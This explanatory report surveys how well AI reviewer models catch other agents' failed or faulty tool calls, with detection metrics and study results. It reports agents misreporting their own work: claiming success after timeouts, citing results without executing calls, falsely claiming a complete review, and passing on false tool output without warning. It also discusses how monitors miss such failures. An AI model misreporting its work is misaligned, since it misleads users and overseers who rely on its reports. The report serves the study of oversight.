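# Can AI models catch other agents' failed tool calls? Detection rates and what they mean for review by a second model

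## Tool calls, the ways they fail, and how catching failures is scored

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps by requesting actions from other software, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Each request is a tool call. It names a tool, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service, and supplies arguments, such as an order number and an amount. Several agents that divide a job between them form a multi-agent system. Because agents and tools both make mistakes, developers often have a second model check the first one's work. This report calls the second model the reviewer; research papers also call it a judge, critic, monitor or verifier.

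*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use in a few symbols. Given a user's query *q*, the agent picks a tool τ and builds a call *c*. The tool returns a payload *z* = τ(*c*), and the agent writes its response *y* from the query, the call and the payload. A payload is valid if it contains usable data for the query, and invalid otherwise. The notation is useful because it separates three kinds of failure. The agent can build a bad call or none at all (*c*), the tool can return a bad payload (*z*), and the agent can misreport a payload that it read (*y*).

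### One refund, four ways to go wrong

For example, an online shop might use two agents, A and B. A customer asks for a refund on order 4417 (step 1). Agent A calls a lookup tool, which returns the item, the price of 40 euros and a note that the parcel has come back (step 2). A calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, and receives a confirmation (step 3). A then writes a short report that the refund was issued (step 4). Agent B reads the report and closes the ticket (step 5). The trace is the record of these five steps, including every message, call and result. B normally sees only step 4, unless the developer passes on more.

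Suppose first that the refund tool times out and A reports success anyway. To notice, B would have to see the tool's result, which contains the timeout message. Even then B would not know whether the money had moved, because a timeout means only that no answer came in time. B would have to check the payment record before ordering a second attempt. How often agents misreport a timeout depends heavily on the set-up. Sethi and colleagues forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to make one lookup and then answer one question, under the kind of prompt operators use. It gave no dishonest answers on the 86 timeout items. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on longer tasks with real files and databases, and 14.7% of the runs with a timeout ended in a wrong or unsupported value asserted as fact. That figure includes every such answer, whatever caused it, so the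 timeouts probably do not account for all of it.

In another version, A transposes two digits and sends 4471, and the tool refunds a stranger's order. The tool works as designed, and its confirmation is true. To catch the error, B would have to see the number in the call alongside the one in the customer's request. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested the effect of such errors by replacing one argument of an agent's first call with a wrong value that the tool would accept, such as another city or another patient's identifier. It compared each run with a clean run of the same task by the same model. Over 1,085 pairs from seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When a panel of three language models graded the same pairs against a short description of each task, the rise was only 2.5 points, which is compatible with no effect.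 The panel was roughly in B's position because it had a task description and an answer, but not the values that the correct calls would have returned. The agents were 2025 models or older and got more than half of the clean runs wrong, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. The panel's limitation applies more generally, because even a more capable grader would lack the tool's values if it weren't given them.

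A can also write "refund issued" without calling the refund tool. To catch this, B would have to see the list of calls and notice that the refund call is missing. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without any executed call in 0 to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. Much of this came from the harness, the program that runs the model and passes its calls to the tools. The harness accepted an action and a final answer in the same output and ended the run before the action took place.

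Current models also make false claims of this kind in better software. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, review sets of files. The tools worked, and the models were under no pressure to deceive. A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a complete review. Someone who reads only the final message cannot tell such a claim from a true one.

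In the last version, the lookup tool returns a stale record from a cache. The record shows no refund for the order, although a clerk issued one that morning, so A refunds it again. Each step of the trace is consistent with the one before it, so B would need evidence from outside A's account to catch the error, either a timestamp showing the record's age or a fresh query to the payment ledger. *RITE* (2026), a study of agents in online retail, counts outdated values, near-duplicate entities and shifted numbers among its silent tool errors.

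Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls a tool failure "loud" if it gives the agent an explicit error, as the timeout does. A "quiet" failure, like the stale record, returns a result of the right type and shape but with the wrong content. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, had already tested whether models notice "silent" tool errors, which carry no error signal. Sethi and colleagues make a similar distinction between signalled and unsignalled failures, but their unsignalled group is wider because it includes results that are visibly empty or blacked out under a status of "ok". Agents notice quiet failures much less often than loud ones.

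The wrong order number, the missing call and the stale record all produce silent failures, which are whole runs that miss their goal without any error or crash. A reviewer that watches only for error messages would pass all three. The first two are not tool failures, loud or quiet, because no tool malfunctioned.

### Errors, failures and where the reviewer stands

An error is a wrong step, and a failure is a run that misses its goal. If A mistypes the order number in the lookup, gets "not found", corrects the number and refunds the right order, the run contains an error but is not a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake in a failed run decisive if the run would succeed once that action was replaced with a correct one and the later steps followed correctly from it. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest counts as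 the decisive one. In the example with the transposed digits, the decisive step is the refund call at step 3.

Runs often succeed despite containing errors. *StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, looked for hallucinated tool calls, meaning calls based on false assumptions about the agent's environment. It found at least one in 46.6% of failed runs and in 32.3% of runs that solved their task. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) examined faults copied from real production incidents. Corrupted values spread further in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could track them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed. A reviewer that flags a corrupted value in a run that passed has judged the call correctly, but the flag counts as a false alarm if the benchmark grades it by how the run ended.

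A reviewer's options also depend on when it checks the work. A reviewer that checks a call before it runs, like the checker in *StateMirror*, sees the arguments and can stop the money from going to a stranger, but it cannot foresee a timeout or inspect a call that A never makes. A downstream agent like B works with whatever A hands over. It can refuse to close the ticket or ask for evidence, but by then a wrong refund has already left the account. A reviewer that reads the trace after the run sees every call and result but cannot prevent any errors. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this last kind of review, built from 148 traces. Each trace consists of structured records, one for each operation in the run. Human annotators found 841 errors in the traces, between five and six per trace on average.

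Some designs review at more than one point. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested starts reviewing once an error has appeared in the trace, and also checks the final answer before the agent delivers it.

### Four tasks called "detection"

Papers use the word "detection" for at least four tasks. The simplest is to say whether anything is wrong with a single call or a whole run. The others are to say where the error is, which agent is at fault, and what kind of error it is. In the transposed-digits example, the four answers are yes, step 3, agent A, and a wrong argument. In the stale-record example, something is wrong at step 2 but arguably neither agent is to blame, and a benchmark that accepts only an agent's name doesn't allow that answer. Chance accuracy also differs between tasks. Random guessing gets the yes-or-no question right half the time but finds the right step out of five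 only a fifth of the time, and real traces are much longer than five steps. A score of 50% can therefore be no better than chance on the yes-or-no question but well above chance on finding the step.

A reviewer that has to name the type of error needs a list of types, and the usual one is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using seven multi-agent frameworks, over 200 tasks and six expert annotators. It has 14 failure modes in three categories: poor specification of the task or the roles, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The verification category covers B's job. If B closes the ticket after reading only the report, that is missing or incomplete verification, which made up 8.2% of the failures they recorded. If B does check but passes a bad refund, that is incorrect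 verification, which made up 9.1%. Together, these two modes accounted for about one in six of the recorded failures, in systems from early 2025.

Later taxonomies extend this one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep a private context. Several MAST modes, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, cannot occur in that setting, but new ones do. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what goes wrong between agents as they deliberate, using only runs that ended in a wrong answer.

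Restricting the data to failed runs is reasonable for a taxonomy, but it makes it impossible to measure how often a reviewer raises false alarms. Benchmarks for failure attribution, the task of naming the responsible agent and step, have this limitation by design. Who&When, the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, holds 184 annotated failures from 127 agent systems and no successful runs, because they define a decisive step as one that can occur only in a failed run. A model under test is told from the start that something went wrong, and it is not penalized for always accusing someone. A high score therefore does not show that the same model would avoid flagging errors in a sound run.

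### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 tool calls, of which 20 are bad and 80 are sound. The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of the 20 bad calls that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of the 80 sound calls that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are bad. F1 combines precision and detection rate as twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. The table compares a reviewer that flags calls selectively with two that don't examine the calls.

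| Reviewer | Bad calls flagged (of 20) | Sound calls flagged (of 80) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 15 | 10 | 75% | 12.5% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Flags every call | 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Flags no call | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 |

A reviewer that flags all 100 calls catches every bad one, but it is useless because someone must still check them all. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. Real systems also raise false alarms. The first monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built only asked a model whether the agent's final answer was fabricated, and it vetoed 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. In Kraishan's experiment, agents monitoring their own tools reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded.

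Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, misleads in the opposite direction, because a reviewer can miss every bad call and still score well. The reviewer that flags nothing is right about the 80 sound calls, so it scores 80%, against 85% for the selective one. Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label traces with their failure modes. Its accuracy against human labels was 0.94, but its recall was 0.77, meaning it missed nearly a quarter of the failure modes that the humans had marked. Precision can also mislead, because it falls when bad calls become rarer, even if the reviewer stays the same.

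Many reviewers give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the user sets the threshold for flagging a call. A lower threshold catches more bad calls but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counted as half. The 20 bad and 80 sound calls form 1,600 such pairs; if the bad call scores higher in 1,280 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.80. A reviewer that gives every call the same score ties on every pair and gets an AUROC of 0.5, equivalent to chance. AUROC does not depend on how common bad calls are, but users cannot tell from it which threshold to use or how many false alarms that threshold would raise.

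All of these figures depend on knowing which calls were bad. Researchers who inject faults know where they are, but those who collect natural mistakes rely on human annotators, who can agree with one another and still be wrong. Gurram had three people label 100 traces, and they were unanimous on 91. He then compared their majority verdicts with those of a program that recomputed what the tools should have returned. The two disagreed on 18 traces. The recomputed values supported the program in 16 and the annotators in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without calling any tool. The annotators had judged the answers against short task descriptions that did not contain the correct values.

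## Noticing a bad tool result, first-hand or through another agent's report

The agent that made a tool call is well placed to notice a bad result because its context includes the reason for the call, the full arguments and the full result. Agent B in the refund example may see neither the arguments nor the result. Most of the evidence is about agents reading their own tool results. Their detection rates are not a strict upper limit for a reviewer, because an agent in the middle of a task may read less critically than a model whose only job is to check.

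### Error messages and plausible wrong values

To measure whether agents notice bad tool results, Kraishan broke tools on purpose. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. Its tools are small programs, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel-booking service, that keep track of their own state. The user makes several requests in turn, five in the median task, and the agent calls tools until it can answer each one.

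A layer between the agent and its tools injected one fault into each faulty trial. Three of the four fault types were loud: a timeout, a tool that had become unavailable, and an error about an unknown argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter. The fourth was silent corruption, in which the call succeeded but the layer changed a number in the result by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list, or replaced a field. The environment stayed correct, and later calls worked normally.

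Kraishan tested six models, a pair from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had one version that reasons at length before it answers and one that does not. None of the six is a leading model of 2026. Of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan excluded 226 in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool.

To determine whether an agent had noticed a bad result, a judge model read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, then decided whether the agent had "treated the result as a problem". The judge was not told whether the trial contained a fault. For fault-free trials, it read a call from the middle of the run. The judge agreed with Kraishan's own hand labels on 85.9% of 92 trials, a Cohen's κ of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A finer scheme, with a separate label for agents that noticed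 an anomaly and explained it away, reached a κ of only 0.47, and Kraishan bases no claims on it.

| Condition | Treated as a problem (95% interval) | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| All loud failures | 91.3% (88.3 to 94.1%) | 936 |
| – tool times out | 91.6% (88.0 to 94.5%) | 379 |
| – tool is unavailable | 91.2% (86.5 to 95.2%) | 273 |
| – parameter has a new name | 91.2% (86.3 to 95.4%) | 284 |
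| Silent corruption | 58.8% (45.7 to 71.2%) | 374 |
| No fault, call succeeded | 26.8% (17.8 to 36.5%) | 306 |

The three loud faults require different responses (a retry, another tool, or new arguments), but their detection rates are within one percentage point of each other. The agents seem to react to the error message more than to the particular problem.

In the last row, agents complained about 26.8% of sound results, so they would also complain about some corrupted ones by luck. Suppose an agent recognises a share *d* of the corrupted values and complains about the rest at the same 26.8% rate. Then 0.588 = *d* + 0.268(1 − *d*), so on this rough model the agents recognised about 44% of the quiet failures. Varying the 26.8% alone over its interval moves that estimate between 35% and 50%. The same correction lowers the loud rate only from 91% to 88%.

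The 26.8% excludes fault-free trials in which the tool returned a genuine error, such as an authentication message. Agents acknowledged 90% of those errors, as they should.

Some corrupted values show no sign of being wrong. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is clearly an error, but a share price that is 30% too high looks normal until a later call returns the true one. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of how to interpret fault-injection tests, points out that evidence against an injected error may appear in time, too late or never. Kraishan's 41% miss rate for silent corruption therefore includes both oversights and faults that even a careful reader could not have caught, in unknown proportions.

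More reasoning did not help. Across matched trials, the reasoning versions treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. Both differences are clear only in the Qwen pair, and three pairs are too few to support a general claim about reasoning models.

It is unclear whether noticing a fault helps an agent recover. The environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run in 55.6% of trials where the agent noticed the fault and 55.7% of the other trials. Within a given fault type, noticing was associated with better recovery, but the association weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also adjusted for the model. This measure of recovery covers only the state of the environment, so a wrong value that the agent only reports to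 the user doesn't count as a failure.

Kraishan added a line to the prompt of the two Claude models asking them to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The detection rate rose by 0.6 points in one model and 2.5 in the other, both within the noise, and the rate for quiet failures went from 60.6% to 59.6%. In *Tools Fail*, Sun and colleagues found that a short disclaimer did improve the detection of silent errors. The results may differ because their models judged a single output on request, while Kraishan's had to interrupt a plan.

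Making errors more prominent does not help with quiet failures either. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) built a layer that finds failed calls by their error flags and error text and can restate the failure in a new user turn. On explicit errors in another benchmark, ToolMaze, the layer raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It brought no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks. A corrupted value carries no error text, so this kind of layer does not detect it.

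### Recognising a wrong call and correcting it

In those trials the tools were at fault. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CRITICTOOL*, mostly tested the other case, in which the tool works and the call is wrong. They sorted the errors that models make in existing benchmarks into five patterns:

- **Tool selection:** the agent calls a real tool that does not suit the task.
- **Tool hallucination:** it calls a tool that does not exist.
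- **Parameter key:** it omits a required parameter or adds one that does not belong.
- **Parameter value:** it passes a wrong value, often one in the wrong format.
- **Environment error:** the call is correct, but the service times out or denies permission.

To plant an error, the researchers cut off a correct sequence of calls at a random step and replaced the last call with a faulty one, either collected from real runs or written by GPT-4o in imitation of them. The tool's response came from a cache, from running the call, or from GPT-4o simulating the tool. Of the generated errors, 18.63% passed manual filtering. The final set, which includes some cases with no error, has 1,490 basic cases and 1,250 harder ones with longer contexts, extra tools or muddled requests.

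The tested model then had to take the next step and received two separate scores, one for recognising that the previous call was wrong and naming the pattern, and one for producing the right call. The planted mistakes were usually not the tested model's own, although the benchmark's subtitle refers to self-critique and the conversation presented them as if they were.

| Planted error | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
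|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 10.2 / 56.3 | 23.4 / 59.2 | 14.1 / 49.7 | 36.9 / 55.9 |
| Tool hallucination | 93.3 / 65.7 | 97.7 / 70.4 | 94.5 / 51.2 | 94.0 / 59.3 |
| Parameter key | 93.2 / 90.6 | 79.7 / 92.8 | 90.8 / 78.6 | 95.4 / 91.1 |
| Parameter value | 94.1 / 90.8 | 86.2 / 90.2 | 91.5 / 83.2 | 97.0 / 93.7 |

*Scores out of 100 for recognising the error / for correcting it.*

A non-existent tool or an invalid parameter usually triggers an error message, and these four models recognised such errors in 80 to 98% of cases. An unsuitable tool with valid arguments returns a normal-looking result, and recognition fell to between 10 and 37%. Kraishan's data show the same split. The high scores for wrong parameter values therefore do not apply to the transposed order number in the refund example. Order 4471 exists, so the tool accepts it and returns no error, which makes the case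 more like a badly chosen tool than a badly formatted value.

Neither score is consistently higher than the other. GPT-4o recognised 23% of the wrongly chosen tools but scored 59 for the next call, so it often moved to the right tool without saying that the previous one was wrong. With hallucinated tools, it recognised nearly every error but corrected fewer. Anyone who relies on agents to report their own mistakes will therefore miss some that the agents correct without comment, and can't assume that every reported mistake has been corrected.

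For environment errors, Huang and colleagues scored whether the model retried a limited number of times and then moved on or stopped, not whether it recognized the error. GPT-4o limited its retries in this way in 92% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 56%.

Weaker models tended to mark correct steps as errors, but the overall detection score (78.7 for GPT-4o, 86.1 for Qwen2.5 72B) pools cases with and without an error, so it does not give a false-alarm rate. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would probably score higher, though the gap between signalled and unsignalled errors also appears in Kraishan's newer set.

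### Sound results that the agent does not use

An agent can also receive a correct result and report something else. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would probably remember, such as an unexpected share price. The returned value counts as correct. The other 250 are control tasks that the agent should answer without a tool.

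Soni sorts the failures on the 750 tasks into three groups: skipping the tool, calling it but ignoring the result, and calling it but adding invented details. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, handled 86.3% of the tasks cleanly. Most failures were skipped calls, which occurred in 12 to 29% of tasks depending on the model. Seventeen models ignored the result in 0.7 to 5.5% of tasks, while Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11.2% and Llama 3.1 8B in 30.4%. No model added invented details in more than 2.4% of tasks.

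Three raters produced these labels by majority vote: a program that checked whether the answer contained the expected value, and two language models acting as judges. The program agreed with each judge at a κ of about 0.65, and the judges agreed with each other at 0.77. Agreement was lower on the failures that matter most here, at 0.53 for ignored results and 0.60 for invented details. The program often missed faithful paraphrases, and the two judges outvoted it in 8.4% of all judgments. That is more than the share of ignored results for most tested models, so small differences between those models in this category mean little. Soni notes that the two judges may also make the same mistakes.

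The benchmark gives an agent credit for using its tool's output over its own memory, so a low rate of ignored results doesn't show that the agent can detect bad ones. An agent that accepted every result would score well on the tasks that need a tool, but it would never catch a corrupted result.

### Wrong results that the agent passes on

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran almost the reverse experiment in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (earlier titled *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*). They gave 14 models a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent (a second language model that the first can call for help), and corrupted the results they returned. Their main measure is the adoption rate, the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer after it had appeared in a tool result.

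In the search condition, the researchers rewrote real search results to support a fixed wrong answer to each of 418 factual questions. When the wrong answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, agents adopted it in 68.0% of runs. When the wrong answer belonged to an unrelated question, so that the results named "11" as chancellor, agents still adopted it in 12.6% of runs. For the code executor, the researchers scaled the printed numbers up or down by a factor of at most two and reversed the sign in half of the problems. Agents adopted 35.5% of these altered outputs.

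A search tool exists to supply what the model does not know, so high adoption alone does not prove a fault. Yang and colleagues therefore separately examined questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool. Models gave up their correct answer in 56.4% of these cases when given a plausible but false search result, and in 33.5% when given a false calculation. More capable models did only somewhat better. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false answers and gave up correct ones in 33 to 40% of cases.

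Models can notice a false result and still adopt it. When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of cases and stated the correct value in 64 to 73%. This was much rarer for the GPT models, though only summaries of their reasoning were available. Across search and calculation, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained adopted false content included a warning to the user. The figure falls to 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, the only model that warned fairly often in search.

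Given these findings, the true rate of noticing may be higher than Kraishan's 58.8%. Kraishan counted only what agents wrote after the faulty call, so an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. Anyone downstream still can't use a doubt that the agent doesn't pass on.

Yang and colleagues tested several prompts on six models and found modest effects. Telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of bad results from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations, and left accuracy on correct results almost unchanged. Telling agents to compare results with their own knowledge lowered search adoption further, to 67.6%, but also reduced accuracy by 3.3 points when the search results were right. Together with Kraishan's null result, this suggests that a prompt can shift behaviour by a few points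 but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

### How quiet failures arise in working software

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for existing faults rather than the artificial ones discussed so far. They audited 15 biological databases and analysis tools in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific software. The agent calls a wrapper, a small piece of code that translates the call into a request to the database's programming interface (API), and the answer travels back the same way. Information can be lost at each layer. The researchers define a "silent failure" as a call that appears to succeed although the information is incomplete or altered and the agent and user are not told. Most of these are quiet tool failures in the terms used here.

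A language model compared documentation, web pages and code to identify possible defects, and an agent running on a small Gemini model then made the calls. Manual checks confirmed failures in 91 of 198 test cases. Of these, 52 came from the API and 25 from the wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields.

In some examples, the tool result gives the agent little sign that anything is missing. The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows the probability that a peptide kills microbes and the probability that it damages blood cells. The API leaves out both fields, so an agent does not learn that they exist. ClinVar, which collects reports on genetic variants, marks the submissions that count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper discards that mark. In a few cases, the information arrived intact but the agent misread it. For instance,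 ChIP-Atlas reports statistical significance on a logarithmic scale, and the agent mistook the number for a general confidence score.

The share of 91 in 198 does not measure how common such failures are, because each test case targeted a suspected defect. The audit is more informative about the form they take. Kraishan's corrupted values sometimes contradicted the rest of the conversation, but a missing field creates no such contradiction, so an agent can notice it only if it knows what the full record should contain. Singh and colleagues observed that their agent generally reported explicit failures, such as a denied authorisation, but often said nothing when a wrapper might have cut off a list of results. A reviewer who reads the complete trace has the same difficulty, since the trace records only what the wrapper returned. For such cases, automatically checking the tool's output against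 the expected fields may help more than adding a second reader.

### When only another agent's report arrives

Agent B in the refund example has less information than any agent discussed so far. A's tool fails, A writes a summary, and B must decide from that summary alone whether to trust it. There is very little direct evidence on how often B would notice the failure, and the studies described below do not report that rate.

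The closest experiment is the sub-agent condition of Yang and colleagues. The main agent had to summarise three documents and could call a sub-agent for each, which returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. The researchers had replaced one of the summary's main claims with a false one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer described the design as based on convolution rather than attention. The main agents repeated the false claim in 40.1% of runs on average, ranging from 22.5% to 61.4% across models. When the researchers kept the original claims and added a false one, the average was 27.3%.

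The other 60% of runs do not count as detections, because an agent that condenses three summaries leaves out much of their content and may drop a false claim without having doubted it. A second task supports this reading. Agents had to use a sub-agent's report to answer questions about a long document, and the answer depended on the falsified claim. They adopted the claim in 94.7% of runs.

This experiment differs from B's situation in two ways. The researchers edited the sub-agent's report directly rather than making its tools fail. They also measured whether the main agent adopted the false content, not whether it voiced doubt. The results therefore give an idea of how much false content gets through a handover, but not a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for B.

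The first-hand results allow some inference about the missing step. When a tool fails quietly, B can learn of the problem if A notices and reports it. In the runs where agents passed on false search results or calculations, about one answer in 24 included a warning. In the rest, B would read an ordinary, confident statement and could question it only by using its own knowledge or calling the tool again. When a tool fails loudly, A almost always knows, and B's chances of finding out depend mainly on whether A reports the failure honestly, which varies with the set-up.

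One result suggests that a second reader may have an advantage, at least with calculations. Yang and colleagues showed six models the same false numbers. The models adopted them in 40.2% of cases when the numbers appeared as the output of the model's own tool call, 1.8% when they came from the user, and 3.8% when they were background text in the prompt. A reviewer who receives another agent's calculation as text might therefore be more critical of it than the agent that ran the code. This is only a hypothesis, because the conditions also differed in whether the model had access to the tool, and neither search results nor sub-agent reports showed a comparable drop.

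Other researchers have injected faults between agents but measured different outcomes. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes a procedure that alters messages at several points, including tool results returned to the workflow and evidence that one agent hands to a verifier, and then traces how the fault spreads. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) built a tool that can make a call time out, return malformed output, or cut short a message to another agent. They validated it only with delays. A one-second pause at a handover in ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average and by 6.6 seconds in the median run. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), faults also occur at tool and inter-agent boundaries, but they are diagnosed from execution logs,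 not by another agent in the system.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, summarises a more relevant experiment with faults in the messages between agents. Across 29,000 executions, 21% of failures gave no immediate signal. Systems in which agents worked side by side kept 53% task success under these faults, while chains and hierarchies, where each agent depends on the one before or above it, kept about 3%. The review attributes the difference to an alternative path that preserved the evidence. If that is correct, B in the refund example lacks this protection unless it queries the payment ledger itself, because it is at the end of a chain of two.

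A direct test would not be hard to build from these parts. Researchers would break A's tool as Kraishan did and show B either the raw result or only A's summary. They would also include runs without failures to measure B's false alarms.

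## Judging another agent's tool calls step by step

A step-level reviewer receives the task, the history of the run and one pending or completed tool call, and judges that call before the run ends. Agent B in the refund example, by contrast, sees only A's report.

In *ACCORD* (2026), a second agent reviews the main agent's proposed actions before they run, except those that only read data, which run immediately. When an action would change something or declare the task complete, the second agent looks at the task, the history and the proposal, and can make its own read-only calls to check the facts. If it rejects the proposal, the main agent receives the conflicting evidence and proposes again. The second agent can reject only a fixed number of proposals per task, after which further actions run even if it objects.

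Other step-level reviewers return a score. A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. Developers use step scores to pick the best of several attempts, or as feedback when they train an agent. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used automatic labels to train such a model for scientific tools. A step counted as wrong if its code crashed or its search found nothing. For each remaining step, a model finished the problem several times from that point, and the step counted as correct if enough of these attempts reached the known answer. These labels mainly record whether the run could still succeed, so a small mistake that later steps easily fix may count as correct.

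### Human verdicts on 8,509 steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models judge steps, using human labels for 1,000 runs. Five models, from the small Qwen3 4B to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks, 50 from each of four existing benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (research questions that need the web), BFCL (the Berkeley leaderboard that Kraishan also used) and τ²-Bench (customer service under a written policy). A step is one message by the agent, with or without a tool call. User messages and tool results serve only as evidence.

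A step is correct if it is factually right and clearly advances the task. It is neutral if it is reasonable but achieves little, as with an exploratory search or a valid request for a web page that turns out to be missing. It is wrong if it misreads a result, invents evidence, breaks a policy or repeats a failed action without changing anything important. Every later step that depends on an error also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error.

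Two experts labelled each run. They agreed on 89.1% of steps (Cohen's κ = 0.767) and settled the rest by discussion. While labelling, they could see official solutions and suggestions from three language models. The suggestions may have influenced the labels but probably did not decide them, because the final labels matched those models on only 67 to 72% of steps. A separate group that labelled 100 runs without suggestions agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps, which leaves about one step in six open to dispute.

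Fan and colleagues score reviewers on step accuracy and first-error accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of steps, pooled across all runs, on which the reviewer's label matches the human label, so longer runs count for more. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the reviewer and the humans put their first "wrong" label on the same step, or in which neither finds an error.

For example, a customer might ask for a refund on order 4417 and a new delivery address for another order. The agent handles this in five steps, and three reviewers label them:

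| Step | Human label | Reviewer P | Reviewer Q | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up order 4417 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. Searches the help pages, finds nothing useful | neutral | neutral | wrong | correct |
| 3. Refunds order 4471 | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 4. Tells the customer that the refund is on its way | wrong | correct | wrong | correct |
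| 5. Changes the address | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Step accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| First error found at step 3? | | yes | no | no |

Step 4 is wrong because it relies on step 3, while step 5 depends on neither. P and Q have the same step accuracy, but only P finds the first error. Q would have interrupted the agent over a harmless search.

### Scores by model

The researchers tested 20 model configurations, including these ten:

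| Reviewer | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 30B (2507), thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
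| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Most steps in the data are correct, so a reviewer that approved every step would score about 63% on step accuracy, based on the published run lengths and label shares. Eight of the eleven open-source configurations scored less than that. By the same estimate, approving every step would score 77% on the BFCL runs. Only Gemini and Kimi in their thinking modes clearly beat that, while GPT-5.2 with thinking scored 64.9%. The GAIA runs are a better test of skill because only about 38% of their steps are correct. Gemini with thinking scored 79.7% on them.

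The best step accuracy was 81.6%, close to the 84% of labels that a new group of people reproduced, so this measure can't show much further improvement. First-error accuracy has more room to improve, as it was lower than step accuracy for nearly every model. It also fell more in the longest quarter of runs, by 11 to 22 points compared with 4 to 13 for step accuracy. Fan and colleagues suggest that an early mistake makes many later steps wrong, and that recognising those steps as wrong is easier than finding the mistake that caused them.

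First-error accuracy also has a weakness, because a reviewer that never objects gets full credit for every clean run. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, instead uses the harmonic mean of a reviewer's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on clean ones, so a reviewer that approves everything scores zero.

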